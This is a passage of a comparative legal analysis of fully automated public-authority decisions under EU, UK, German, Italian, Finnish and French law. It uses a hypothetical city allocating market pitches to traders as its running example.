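The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on authorities that use "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists most of the relevant uses, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services. Market pitches are a borderline case because one heading in the annex mentions "access to self-employment", but the uses listed under it concern recruiting, selecting and managing workers. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The insurance check and the points system would therefore fall outside the act, as would much of the deterministic software that German authorities now use.

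Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the act does not require them to decide each case. One person could supervise thousands of automated refusals, intervening when something looked wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to every refusal that nobody had looked at.

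Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. A benefit claimant could ask how an AI score influenced an official who exercised real judgment. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so the GDPR remains the main source of the right to an explanation for fully automated decisions.

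Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards, official guidance and national supervisors were not ready. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the agreement on the amendments to 7 May and their entry into force to 27 July, six days before the original start date. According to dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

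According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement also set a new date for the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to make decisions about them. The agreement's effect on Article 86 is less clear, because the article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's classification. A claimant who relied on it today would face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk. For now, people refused by a public authority's software therefore have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

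### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new wording would drop the reference to a right not to be subject to automated decisions and provide that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases Article 22 already allows. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have taken the decision. The wording on authorising laws would not change.

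The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, which has some merit. People argued for years over whether the present wording of Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right to object, and the proposed "only where" is clearer. The change to the contract exception also addresses a real problem. A person could make almost any decision given enough time, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever "necessary" for a contract.

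*Beyond Simplification*, by the digital rights network EDRi, criticizes both changes. It describes the proposal as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions, and warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The objection to the contract exception is strong, because the new wording gives "necessary" very little effect. The objection to the general wording is weaker, because "only where" still prohibits everything outside the three cases. However, courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission less strictly.

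This matters less to public authorities than to companies, since authorities seldom use the contract exception and would still need an authorising law. Removing the word "right" could affect them, though. A trader with a right can base a complaint on it directly, but without it she might have to argue that a rule addressed to the city also protects her personally.

The Council, in which the member states' governments negotiate, has changed its position on the amendment. The text that its presidency circulated on 20 February 2026 deleted the amendment and the recital explaining it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion and urged the governments to reject any reopening of the article.

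The governments reopened Article 22 within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note of 17 April, reports that several delegations had asked for a compromise. The new version kept both the prohibition and the "right", left the exceptions as they are in the GDPR, and moved the clarification about contracts into a recital. A draft of 21 May by the Council of the EU (2026) merges the article's first two paragraphs but still guarantees the three rights only for decisions based on contracts or consent. It does not extend them to decisions authorised by law, so people refused by an authority would still depend on the SCHUFA judgment for those rights.

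Another part of the package may affect traders more. People request the explanation described in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment through the right of access, and the Commission proposed letting controllers refuse or charge for access requests that people make "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A trader who asks how the software ranked her because she wants to win a pitch has such a purpose. The May draft is better for her because the city would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. But its recital gives as one example a "deliberate intention to adversely affect and burden public authorities", and an office that receives requests from thirty refused traders may be tempted to conclude that they have this intention.

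Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, points out that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The article reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which argues that the digital omnibus package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU and that the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment. Many governments also complained about the missing assessment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, concedes that its absence made the proposal harder to examine. The note also defends leaving the GDPR's core concepts alone, arguing that larger changes could create legal uncertainty without making the rules much simpler. Business groups wanted larger changes, and *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation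 Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the governments agreed in October 2026, and expects the European Parliament to reach its own position in February 2027. Parliament has many amendments to consider first. noyb's *Ranking* covers over 1,000 amendments to the package's rules on the GDPR and electronic privacy. As of December 2026, the package is still a proposal. Every draft from November 2025 to May 2026 kept the exception for authorising laws, so a legislature writing such a law now can reasonably plan on the present requirements.

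### The United Kingdom's general permission

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. In most cases, a controller may now make a significant decision by machine alone without relying on a contract, consent or an authorising law.

Article 22A requires controllers to consider how far profiling produced a decision when they judge whether a human was meaningfully involved. Article 22B still prohibits automated decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The safeguards in Article 22C apply to all significant automated decisions, whether or not they use sensitive data. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation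 what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

A British city would still need a legal power to issue permits and a lawful basis for using the traders' data. But it would not need a law that mentions automation, so it could introduce the ranking software without asking any legislature. This is the main loss compared with the EU rule. If a ministry or council can automate a whole class of decisions by internal instruction, the people affected may first hear of it when they are refused.

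The British text is better in one respect for people who deal with public authorities, because the article itself gives them the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. The EU text leaves both rights to each authorising law, and the CJEU had to supply the minimum. The value of the British rule therefore depends on whether the human who intervenes really reconsiders the case. The trader in seventy-fourth place could demand that an official look at her application again in either system, but only in the EU could she also argue that the city had no right to let the software refuse her without an authorising law.

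## Deciding whether the law leaves the authority discretion

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the city may leave a decision to software only if the city has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This restriction applies even if a law allows automated permits and contains every safeguard the CJEU expects. A court therefore has to work out how much choice the market regulations leave the city.

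The other condition in section 35a is that a legal provision must permit full automation. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) explains that this can be an act of parliament, a government regulation or a municipal by-law, although parliament must decide the matter itself where it is essential to fundamental rights. An internal guideline is not sufficient. So a city council could permit automated notices to traders in a by-law, but the market office could not permit them by instruction.

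Most of Germany applies the same test. Ludwigs and Velling count seven states that had copied section 35a by 2023 and six that applied the federal act by reference. Bremen and Thuringia had no such provision, which probably makes full automation unlawful there unless a specific law allows it. Bavaria and later Hesse loosened the condition on discretion. A draft published by the Austrian parliament would allow fully automated decisions in Austria too.

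### Why parliament excluded discretion

German lawyers argued for decades about whether a machine could issue an administrative act. Karl Zeidler wrote in 1959 that an act of public authority requires an act of human will. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that officials supply this will when they decide to hand a procedure to a machine. Section 35a settled the dispute in Bull's favour, so people can challenge an automated notice like any other.

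The finance committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, added section 35a to the tax reform in May 2016. The state government of Hesse copied the provision in its *Gesetzentwurf der Landesregierung für ein Gesetz zur Förderung der elektronischen Verwaltung* (2018) and reprinted the committee's reasons word for word. The committee accepted that nobody exercises will in the individual case when a system is fully automatic. The act of will happens earlier, when the system is programmed, and that is enough if the law dictates the result. But the committee wrote that discretion requires a human act of will, as does the individual assessment of a set of facts.

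This does not explain why officials can program one kind of decision in advance but not the other. Officials who write a points system for traders also exercise their will in advance, and the French Conseil constitutionnel accepted that.

The committee gave a better reason when discussing how authorities investigate facts, namely that automatic procedures need a high degree of standardisation. Software can take account of an unusual situation only if somebody thought of it when setting up the system, so the system may decide unforeseen cases wrongly. Ludwigs and Velling also trace the bar to the need for justice in the individual case. Legislatures often grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and an authority that settles everything in advance defeats much of the discretion's purpose.

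Unforeseen facts can also make a decision wrong when the authority has no discretion, and the act relies on sending those unusual cases to an official. Parliament could have done the same for discretionary decisions and let software decide the ordinary cases, but unusual cases are harder to recognise there. The insurance check depends on a short, fixed list of facts. When a city chooses among ninety traders, almost anything about a trader or the market might matter, so nobody can write a complete list of the facts that should make the software send a case to an official.

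The requirement of a legal provision has a different purpose, which is to let the legislature pick the procedures suitable for automation and to protect its freedom to change the law. Once software applies a statute, an amendment has little practical effect until programmers have rewritten the software, which can take a long time. Ludwigs and Velling point out that section 35a lets the legislature decide where this delay is acceptable.

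### The test for taxes and social benefits

Parliament set a different test for tax offices and social authorities, which have their own procedural codes. The test is in section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung, also translated as Tax Code) and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code.

| | Section 35a | Section 155(4) Fiscal Code | Section 31a Social Code Book X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Administrative acts in general | Tax assessments and the crediting of tax already paid | Administrative acts in social law |
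| Further legal provision needed | Yes | No | No |
| Condition | Neither discretion nor a margin of assessment | No reason for an official to handle the individual case | No reason for an official to handle the individual case |

A lawyer can apply section 35a before any application arrives by reading the law that the authority will apply. The other two provisions depend on the individual case. For example, two tax returns can fall under the same tax rules even though only one gives a reason to involve an official.

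The finance committee explained that section 31a requires an official to act if there is discretion or a margin of assessment, or if software cannot apply one of the legal conditions to the facts. In this respect the test for social benefits is stricter than section 35a, because it also requires an official for difficult decisions that involve no choice. Full automation is typically used to adjust current benefits by the same rule in a large number of similar cases.

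Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see an advantage in this wording because authorities can apply it in line with technical progress. The drawback is that authorities also judge for themselves how far technology has progressed. A tax office that comes to trust better software can send fewer returns to officials without a new vote in parliament.

### How cases reach an official

The tax procedure has two main ways of finding cases that need a person. The first, the free-text field in the tax return, gives taxpayers some control but only helps those who realise that their case is unusual.

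The second is a risk management system, software that flags returns for checking. The government bill of 2016, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/7457*, sets four minimum requirements for it:

- It must select enough returns at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must check whatever the system flags.
- Officials must be able to pick returns for full examination themselves.
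- The authority must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The random sample is the most valuable of these. If officials only checked flagged returns, they would never discover the errors the filter misses. The sample also guards against a one-sided filter. Tax offices must take account of facts in the taxpayer's favour, but a filter tuned to find lost revenue is more likely to flag an implausible deduction than one the taxpayer forgot to claim.

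Tax offices must not publish details of the filter if this could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. Secrecy makes sense because people who knew the threshold for checking travel expenses could claim just below it. But taxpayers then cannot tell how well the filter finds mistakes that make them pay too much.

The general act has no such mechanism. Its section 24 only requires an authority using automatic equipment to consider relevant facts that the person has stated and that the automatic procedure would not have found. Suppose the city's software refuses a trader because the name on her insurance certificate differs from the name on her application. An official must look at the case if she has written that she recently married. If she has written only that she loves the market, the case can go back to the software, because the committee did not want every remark to trigger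 an individual examination.

Under German law, a case that goes back to the software still counts as fully automated, but not if an official decides it because the statement affected the result. Some authorities go further and send all refusals of a benefit or permit to an official, so the software can only approve applications. A city could do this for the insurance check with little extra work, since most traders presumably have insurance.

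### Vague terms that courts review in full

The city has no margin of assessment when it judges whether a trader is "unreliable", so the wording of section 35a does not stop software from making that finding.

Constitutional case law sets the limits of the margin of assessment. Michael Sachs traces this case law in *Verwaltungsverfahrens- und Personenstandsrecht als Konkretisierungsaufgabe* (Ziekow and Stelkens, eds., 2020). In a 1991 case about examinations, the Federal Constitutional Court said that a term can be so vague, and its subject so complex, that judicial review reaches its limits. In 2011 it held that an authority's right to make the final decision needs a basis in statute, but left open whether there could be exceptions.

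A 2018 case about wind turbines complicates this. Authorities had refused to permit turbines because of the danger to red kites, a protected bird of prey. The court assumed that science could not determine the actual risk. It held that courts then reach a factual limit on what they can review, and that this limit needs no basis in statute. If the limit does not count as a margin of assessment, section 35a would allow software to decide on the turbines, although no court could fully check the decision. A legislature is unlikely to permit that, but the example suggests that the margin of assessment is a poor guide to which decisions are too hard for a machine.

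Several German scholars would therefore extend the bar to all legal terms that are difficult to apply. They argue that parliament ruled out full automation where authorities have a margin of assessment because such decisions are complex, and that many decisions without a margin are equally complex. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think, for example, that algorithms cannot determine whether there is a "prevailing public interest", even though courts review that question in full.

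Ludwigs and Velling reply that neither the wording nor the history of section 35a supports the extension. They are right about the wording, but the history is less clear, because the committee wrote that the individual assessment of facts requires human will. There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading. If software wrongly classifies a trader as unreliable, a court can substitute its own finding, but it cannot re-mark an examination that software has marked badly, so perhaps nobody will ever re-mark it.

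The dispute matters less in practice than it seems to. Whether a trader is unreliable usually depends on facts that an automatic procedure would not find, such as why she broke the hygiene rules and what she has done since. Once she states them, section 24 requires the city to consider them. A sensible legislature would permit automation only for findings that software can take from a register, such as a trading ban that is still in force.

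### Discretion with only one lawful outcome

Sometimes an authority has discretion on paper, but only one decision would be lawful. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. Ludwigs and Velling would allow automation in such cases because the authority has in substance no choice, but only if the reason for the reduction is general.

If only fifty-five qualified traders apply for the sixty pitches, the city cannot refuse any of them for lack of space, and software can establish this by counting. If the city has promised one trader a pitch in writing, it may have to keep the promise, which would also reduce its discretion to zero, but only an official who has read the letter would know about it.

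Automation is also ruled out where a statute only suggests a normal result, because the authority must still check whether the case is unusual enough to justify a different one, and this check is part of exercising discretion.

### Discretion fixed by internal guidelines

Authorities that make the same discretionary decision thousands of times usually write guidelines. Because authorities must treat like cases alike, they cannot depart from their own practice without a reason. Ludwigs and Velling count such guidelines among the general reasons that can reduce discretion to zero and so allow automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case.

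Drone operators have to register with the Federal Aviation Office, which could charge a fee of between €20 and €50. Under its internal fee scale, it always charged companies €50. Ludwigs and Velling think the office could have argued that it no longer had any choice.

The federal transport ministry did not rely on this argument. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Einführung automatisierter Verwaltungsakte im Anwendungsbereich der Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2019/947* (2024), a regulation submitted to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, treated the fee range as discretion that blocked automation. The ministry therefore replaced the range with fixed fees of €20 for individuals, €50 for companies and €5 for each member whom an air sports association registers. It expected the regulation to save the public 12,000 hours and businesses about €110,000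 a year.

The regulation also permits automated certificates for drone pilots and gives them the right to state their view and the right to have an official decide. If a pilot uses either right, or there is another reason for an official to handle the case, the decision may no longer be automated. The ministry thus combined the strict condition in section 35a with the case-by-case test from tax law, and the two work well together.

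The ministry's reading of section 35a is safer for three reasons. First, a guideline settles only typical cases. The authority must remain free to depart from it in unusual ones, and software programmed only with the guideline will never do so. Second, section 35a prevents an authority from permitting automation by internal guideline, so it would be odd if the same guideline could remove the discretion that bars automation. Third, where parliament wanted general instructions to be enough, it wrote this into the law. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets software attach conditions to a tax assessment, normally a discretionary decision, if a finance ministry has ordered this in general terms.

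With a fixed fee, a small company that has a good reason to pay only €20 can no longer ask to do so. This loss was mostly theoretical, because the office had charged every company €50 anyway. Companies can also now read the fee in a published schedule, whereas before it was in an internal document they could not see. In cases like this one, section 35a prevents very little automation, but it requires the government to turn an internal practice into a public rule first.

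The city could try the same with its market. It cannot lawfully automate decisions using its points system while the system remains a guideline. If the council adopted the points in a by-law that left officials no choice, the software would only have to add them up. But a by-law cannot remove discretion that a higher-ranking statute requires the city to exercise. German courts also require that newcomers have a realistic chance of a pitch, so a scheme that rewarded only long-standing traders would be unlawful whether a person or a machine applied it.

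### A car, a pitch and a late fee

Vehicle registration meets the test most easily. The Road Traffic Act permits automation, and the office must register a car if the owner meets the conditions, such as having insurance. Software can check these conditions against databases. The government opened the standard procedures for private individuals in stages from 2015.

Only part of the decision on a market permit can be automated. If a by-law permits automation and contains safeguards, software could refuse uninsured traders and, in a year with sixty pitches, admit all fifty-five qualified traders. If the city wants to use the same system every year, an official must take over whenever there are too few pitches for the qualified traders, and must actually choose who gets one.

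Suppose a trader pays her market fee three weeks late, owes a €30 surcharge, and asks the city to waive it because she was in hospital. If the law fixes the surcharge and permits automated notices, software can impose it. But German law typically allows the authority to waive a charge if collecting it would be unfair in the individual case, so the decision on her request involves discretion.

The city might have a guideline to waive the fee for hospital stays of at least seven days. The trader was in hospital for six days and then spent two weeks at home unable to walk. An official would probably see that the reason for the guideline applies to her too, but software applying the guideline would refuse her the waiver.

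### What German authorities have automated

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only two practical examples of decisions under section 35a, the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. They also cite provisions in the laws on electrical equipment, batteries and federal travel expenses. That makes five laws in the nine years since January 2017, plus the rules on drones. Tax assessments, which have their own legal basis, remain the pioneering use.

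Some automation is much older than section 35a. In German law, a red traffic light is an administrative act addressed to everyone who approaches it. Read literally, section 35a would require a legal provision permitting traffic lights and computers that mark multiple-choice examinations. Ludwigs and Velling would exempt both uses because neither carries the dangers that section 35a is meant to prevent. Other scholars find the permission for traffic lights in the road traffic regulations, and ask whether the marking software makes a decision or only prepares the examiners' decision.

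One critic, Stegmüller, called the condition about discretion a "massive brake" on electronic government. The drone fee partly supports this, since the government had to change a regulation before authorities could charge the €50 automatically. But the condition does not explain why authorities have automated so few decisions that involve no discretion, most of which still lack a legal provision permitting automation.

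Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe other obstacles. The federal government and the sixteen states can each choose a strategy for digital communication, and authorities have hardly begun to share data, which would let people supply it only once. Software cannot register a car or check an insurance certificate without access to the records. Removing the condition about discretion would therefore probably do little for routine decisions, which are the easiest to automate.

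### When an authority breaches section 35a

A void administrative act has no legal effect, and people can ignore it. An act that is merely unlawful remains binding unless the person affected challenges it, normally within a month. A breach of section 35a usually makes the act only unlawful, because voidness requires a serious and obvious defect, and the line between full automation and software that assists an official is seldom obvious. Ludwigs and Velling cite the view that an automated act is void only after an especially gross breach, for example if an authority automates a plainly unsuitable procedure and the results are openly discriminatory.

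The consequences of unlawful automation depend on whether the authority had any choice. If a city's software refuses an uninsured trader and no legal provision permits the automation, the refusal is unlawful. But a German court will not annul an act for a procedural error that obviously had no influence on the result. The law required the city to refuse her anyway, so she gains nothing by suing.

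Courts have also allowed authorities to cure this kind of error. Public broadcasters have had a legal basis for automated fee notices only since June 2020, and recipients of such notices went to court. In December 2021, the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia held that the broadcaster had in any event cured any breach of section 35a when it ruled on the objection to the notice.

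Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider a cure impossible because a breach of section 35a is not on the act's list of procedural errors that an authority can cure. They also argue that a decision by an official would be a new administrative act rather than a repair of the old one. This is a fair reading of the text, but the courts have held that a cure is possible, and Ludwigs and Velling support them by applying the list by analogy. The ruling changes little for market traders in North Rhine-Westphalia, because they normally have no objection procedure and so no later decision by an official that could cure the first.

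The position is different if software has ranked ninety traders and refused thirty, because then, besides the procedural error, nobody exercised the discretion that the law gave the city. Ludwigs and Velling treat this as a separate defect that the authority cannot cure. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think it may even make the act void. The refusal seems unlawful rather than void, because a trader reading it cannot tell whether an official chose among the applicants. She should still sue before the deadline. If she does, the court should annul the refusal, since a person might have chosen differently. The city then has to decide again.

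Compensation is harder to obtain, because the person must show that an official culpably breached a duty owed to them and that this caused a loss. Unlawful use of software is not enough by itself. Ludwigs and Velling give the example of a decision that came too late because a case that should have gone to an official did not.

### Italy and Finland

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, has been more permissive than the German parliament. Its leading judgments concerned a national recruitment plan for teachers, in which the education ministry assigned posts using an algorithm. Teachers complained that it had ignored their preferences and sent them to distant provinces.

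In judgment 2270/2019, the court ruled for the teachers because nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. It nevertheless welcomed automation for standardised procedures. It reasoned that software has no discretion of its own, so the authority must exercise its discretion when it designs the system and must provide a definite solution for every possible case, however unlikely. German law also starts from the view that software has no discretion, but draws the opposite conclusion. The Italian solution is difficult to implement because designers must anticipate cases that people usually overlook.

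In Judgment 8472/2019, the court went further and found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It required that people be able to know that an algorithm is in use and understand how it works, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that it not be the only basis of the decision. To meet the last condition, the process must involve a person who can check the automated result and confirm or reject it.

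This condition removes much of the permission the court had just given. If it requires an official to actually check each result, the decision is no longer fully automated, and German law would permit it too. If it requires only that an official could step in, the Italian rule is much more permissive than the German one, but it is then doubtful whether the decision has any basis other than the algorithm. The court also had little need to settle the point, because the ministry was supposed to assign teachers by rank and preference, which left it little discretion.

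Finland came closer to the German position. In 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration lacked a sufficient legal basis for its automated decisions. Parliament responded by adding a general provision, in force since May 2023, to the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that need it.

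The Finnish test is closer to the German tax rule than to section 35a because it depends on what the individual matter requires. The drone office's internal fee scale might have passed this test if the office had concluded that no company's circumstances could affect the fee. For the trader's waiver request, an official would have to judge the hospital stay before the software issued the decision. German law would also allow this, treating the software as assistance to an official.

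Finland requires automated decisions to follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance, which rules out decisions by learned models. Section 35a has no such limit, so a learned model that decided whether a trader's insurance papers were in order could be lawful under section 35a but unlawful in Finland.

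## Checking that the authority controls and can explain the algorithm

A French city may let software choose among ninety qualified traders, but it must control the software and be able to explain to a refused trader how the software handled her application. Both requirements come from the data protection act of June 2018, which the Conseil constitutionnel upheld in decision 2018-765 DC. A French court therefore checks whether the city meets them and does not need to work out how much discretion the market regulations leave.

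### The bill and the senators' objections

In January 2018 the National Assembly's law committee adopted two amendments by Paula Forteza, who was steering the government's bill through the chamber. Forteza's *Amendement n° CL235* (2018) set out when an authority could decide an individual case by algorithm alone, including conditions on notice, appeals and sensitive data.

The bill also required the authority to keep control of the processing and any changes to it. Forteza's *Amendement n° CL237* (2018) added that the purpose of this control is to let the authority explain each decision to the person concerned. Forteza wrote that this would stop authorities from deciding cases with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain. Her example was deep learning, in which training sets the parameters of a large network and individual parameters mean little to a reader.

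The Senate's narrower version of the law, reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), would have allowed full automation only for the strict application of rules to established facts. This would have given France a rule close to section 35a. The final act left this limit out, and on 16 May 2018 a group of senators referred the act to the Conseil constitutionnel.

The senators objected that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations, contrary to the guarantee of rights in the Declaration of 1789, and might also give up their power to make rules. Article 21 of the French constitution gives the prime minister the power to make regulations. The senators argued that an algorithm that revises its own rules, which they called "self-learning", would in effect make regulations itself. They said the authority could not know which rules it had applied, and nobody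 could publish them in advance, as the law requires for regulations.

### How the court answered

In paragraph 69 of its decision, the Conseil constitutionnel concluded that nobody had abandoned any regulatory power. It pointed to the "rules and criteria" that the controller defines in advance, and noted that the act does not let an authority decide without a legal basis or apply any rules other than the law in force.

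This reasoning is convincing for a points system. If officials decide that ten years of trading earn twenty points, they have made the rule, and the software only adds up the points. The reasoning is less convincing as an answer to the complaint about individual assessment, because a trader whose situation the officials did not foresee is assessed only on the facts that the points system covers. The court in effect leaves the rest of her case to the appeal, so the appeal has to examine it properly.

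Paragraph 69 also does not answer the senators' point about self-learning algorithms, because nobody has defined their rules in advance. The court came to these in paragraph 71, after paragraph 70 had set out three conditions that the act already contained. Together the two paragraphs give four conditions for a decision by algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics if the person asks.
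- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal on the basis of the algorithm alone. If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.
- The controller must keep control of the processing and its changes, so that it can explain to the person in detail how the processing was applied to them.

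The court concluded from the duty to disclose that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of any decision if the authority cannot disclose how it works without revealing a secret protected by French law. These secrets include the security of information systems and the investigation of offences. A French official may therefore use a fraud filter that only works while it is secret, but the filter cannot replace the official. German tax offices may keep the details of their risk filter secret while software issues the assessments. A French authority that wanted the same arrangement would have to argue that the filter only selects returns and is not part of the algorithm that produces the assessment.

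The condition on sensitive data is stricter than Article 22(4) of the GDPR, because it has no exception for consent. A French city relying on the general permission could not let software alone assign pitches near the entrance to disabled traders, even if the traders agreed.

The court found these safeguards sufficient and upheld the provision. In the whole act it struck down a single phrase, in an unrelated article.

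### Which systems revise their own rules

The court's best-known sentence follows from the duty to keep control. It bars a self-revising algorithm as the sole basis of a decision only if the algorithm changes its rules "without the control and validation" of the controller. A system may therefore propose new rules as long as the authority checks and approves them. People often leave out the words about control and validation when they quote the sentence, which makes it sound like a ban on any system that learns.

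| System that ranks the traders | Who changes its rules | Can it be the sole basis of a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A table of points written by officials | Officials | Yes |
| A fixed model | Nobody, while it is in use | The sentence does not exclude it, but the city must be able to explain each result |
| A model retrained each quarter, with sign-off | Training proposes changes and the city approves them | As for a fixed model, if the approval is genuine |
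| A system that updates itself in use | The system | No |

The sentence clearly does not cover the rule table. It does not cover a fixed model either, because training produced the model's rules before the city started using it, and the city could test the result first.

Whether the authority controls a retrained model depends on what the official who signs off on it has examined. Suppose the market office retrains its model every quarter on new complaints and inspection reports. Before approving a version, an official could run last season's ninety applications through the old model and the new one, and read every case in which the result changed. If four newcomers drop out of the top sixty, she can find out why and decide whether the city wants that. An official who sees only that accuracy rose from 91 to 92 per cent has checked the model's performance but does not know what changed in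 its rules, so she can hardly be said to control it.

A system that updates itself after every application fails because its rules can change from one trader to the next. Two traders with identical records could get different results on Monday and Thursday, and the city might be unable to reconstruct which rules applied each day. A weekly review would not help, since decisions made between reviews would still use changes that nobody had approved. If the city holds back each change until someone approves it, the system no longer updates itself in use, and the city is in the same position as with quarterly retraining.

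A city might instead approve the updating method in advance and limit it, for example by barring any factor's weight from moving by more than two per cent a month. Whether this is enough is harder to judge. The court spoke of revising rules, and approving a procedure for making rules is not the same as approving the rules. But if the limits are so tight that no change could alter who gets a pitch, the city has arguably settled everything that matters. A court would probably want to see that the city had tested whether the limits were that tight.

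A software supplier may also replace a fixed model that the city rents with a better one overnight. The sentence on self-revision does not literally apply here, because the supplier's engineers made the change. But the controller must also keep control of how the processing changes, and the city has not done so if it first learns of the new version from the results. Its contract should therefore let it refuse or postpone updates, and the city should record which version was used in each case.

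### Whether the decision bars machine learning

Some official texts support a broader reading, under which no learned model may decide alone. Forteza said her amendment would prevent deep learning. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the official commentary on a later case, states in a footnote that the duty to explain "excludes self-learning algorithms".

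The footnote is weaker support than it looks, because it belongs to a commentary and is not part of the ruling. It also goes on to quote the 2018 sentence in full, including the words about control and validation. The senators had used "self-learning" for algorithms that can revise their own rules, so the footnote may refer only to these, not to every trained model.

The narrower reading, that the sentence bars only unsupervised change, is better. If the court had meant to exclude every algorithm that learns, it would have had no reason to mention validation, because the controller would have nothing to validate.

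A learned model that passes this test must still meet the other requirements, and two of them are difficult. One is that the controller must have defined the "rules and criteria" in advance. When a city trains a model on ten years of old applications, it chooses the criteria, such as years of trading and the range of goods, but training determines how much each one counts. The city can argue that it adopted those weights when it approved the finished model. This is plausible if officials have read the weights and could defend them, but much less plausible if there are millions of them.

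The city must also be able to explain the result in detail. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each factor a weight and adds them up, can meet this standard about as well as a points system. With a deep network, the city can say which inputs the network used and how changing one would affect the result, but it can hardly set out the rules that led to the refusal. A language model can easily write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the model actually reached the result.

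Forteza's prediction about deep learning may turn out to be right, but because of the duty to explain rather than the sentence on self-revision. The difference matters because, on the broad reading, an authority could not use even a logistic regression that every refused trader could check with a calculator. On the narrow reading, better methods of explanation could make more complex models lawful without any change in the law.

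### The duties in today's statutes

Article 47 (formerly article 10) of the 1978 act now sets the conditions for full automation. The code on relations between the public and the administration contains wider duties of openness, most of which date from a 2016 act on the digital republic. *France* (2026), a country report in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, counts four such duties.

| Duty | Provision |
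|---|---|
| Publish the rules of the main algorithms used for individual decisions | Code, L. 312-1-3 |
| State on the decision that it was taken on the basis of an algorithm | Code, L. 311-3-1 |
| Explain the algorithm to the person concerned on request | Code, L. 311-3-1 and R. 311-3-1-2 |
| Disclose the source code on request | Code, L. 300-2 |

These duties also apply when an official decides with the help of an algorithm. A French trader can therefore ask how a ranking influenced the official who refused her, although neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the 2018 decision would help her.

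On request, the authority must tell her how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weightings applied to her situation, and what operations it carried out. This is more specific than the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by the GDPR. If the city told her only that she would have ranked fifty-eighth with two more years of trading, it would not have given her the weightings.

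The duty to publish does not apply to bodies with fewer staff than a threshold set by decree. To help the others, Etalab, the government's open data team, wrote *Fiche pratique : l'inventaire des principaux traitements algorithmiques* (2021), a guide to drawing up an inventory of the algorithms they use for individual decisions.

Only one of these duties has an explicit penalty. A fully automated decision is void if it does not mention the algorithm. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this penalty is so narrow. Authorities were slow to comply with the 2016 duty, so the Senate proposed adding the penalty to L. 311-3-1, which would have applied it to every decision based on an algorithm. The government accepted the penalty but moved it to the article of the 1978 act that deals only with fully automated decisions.

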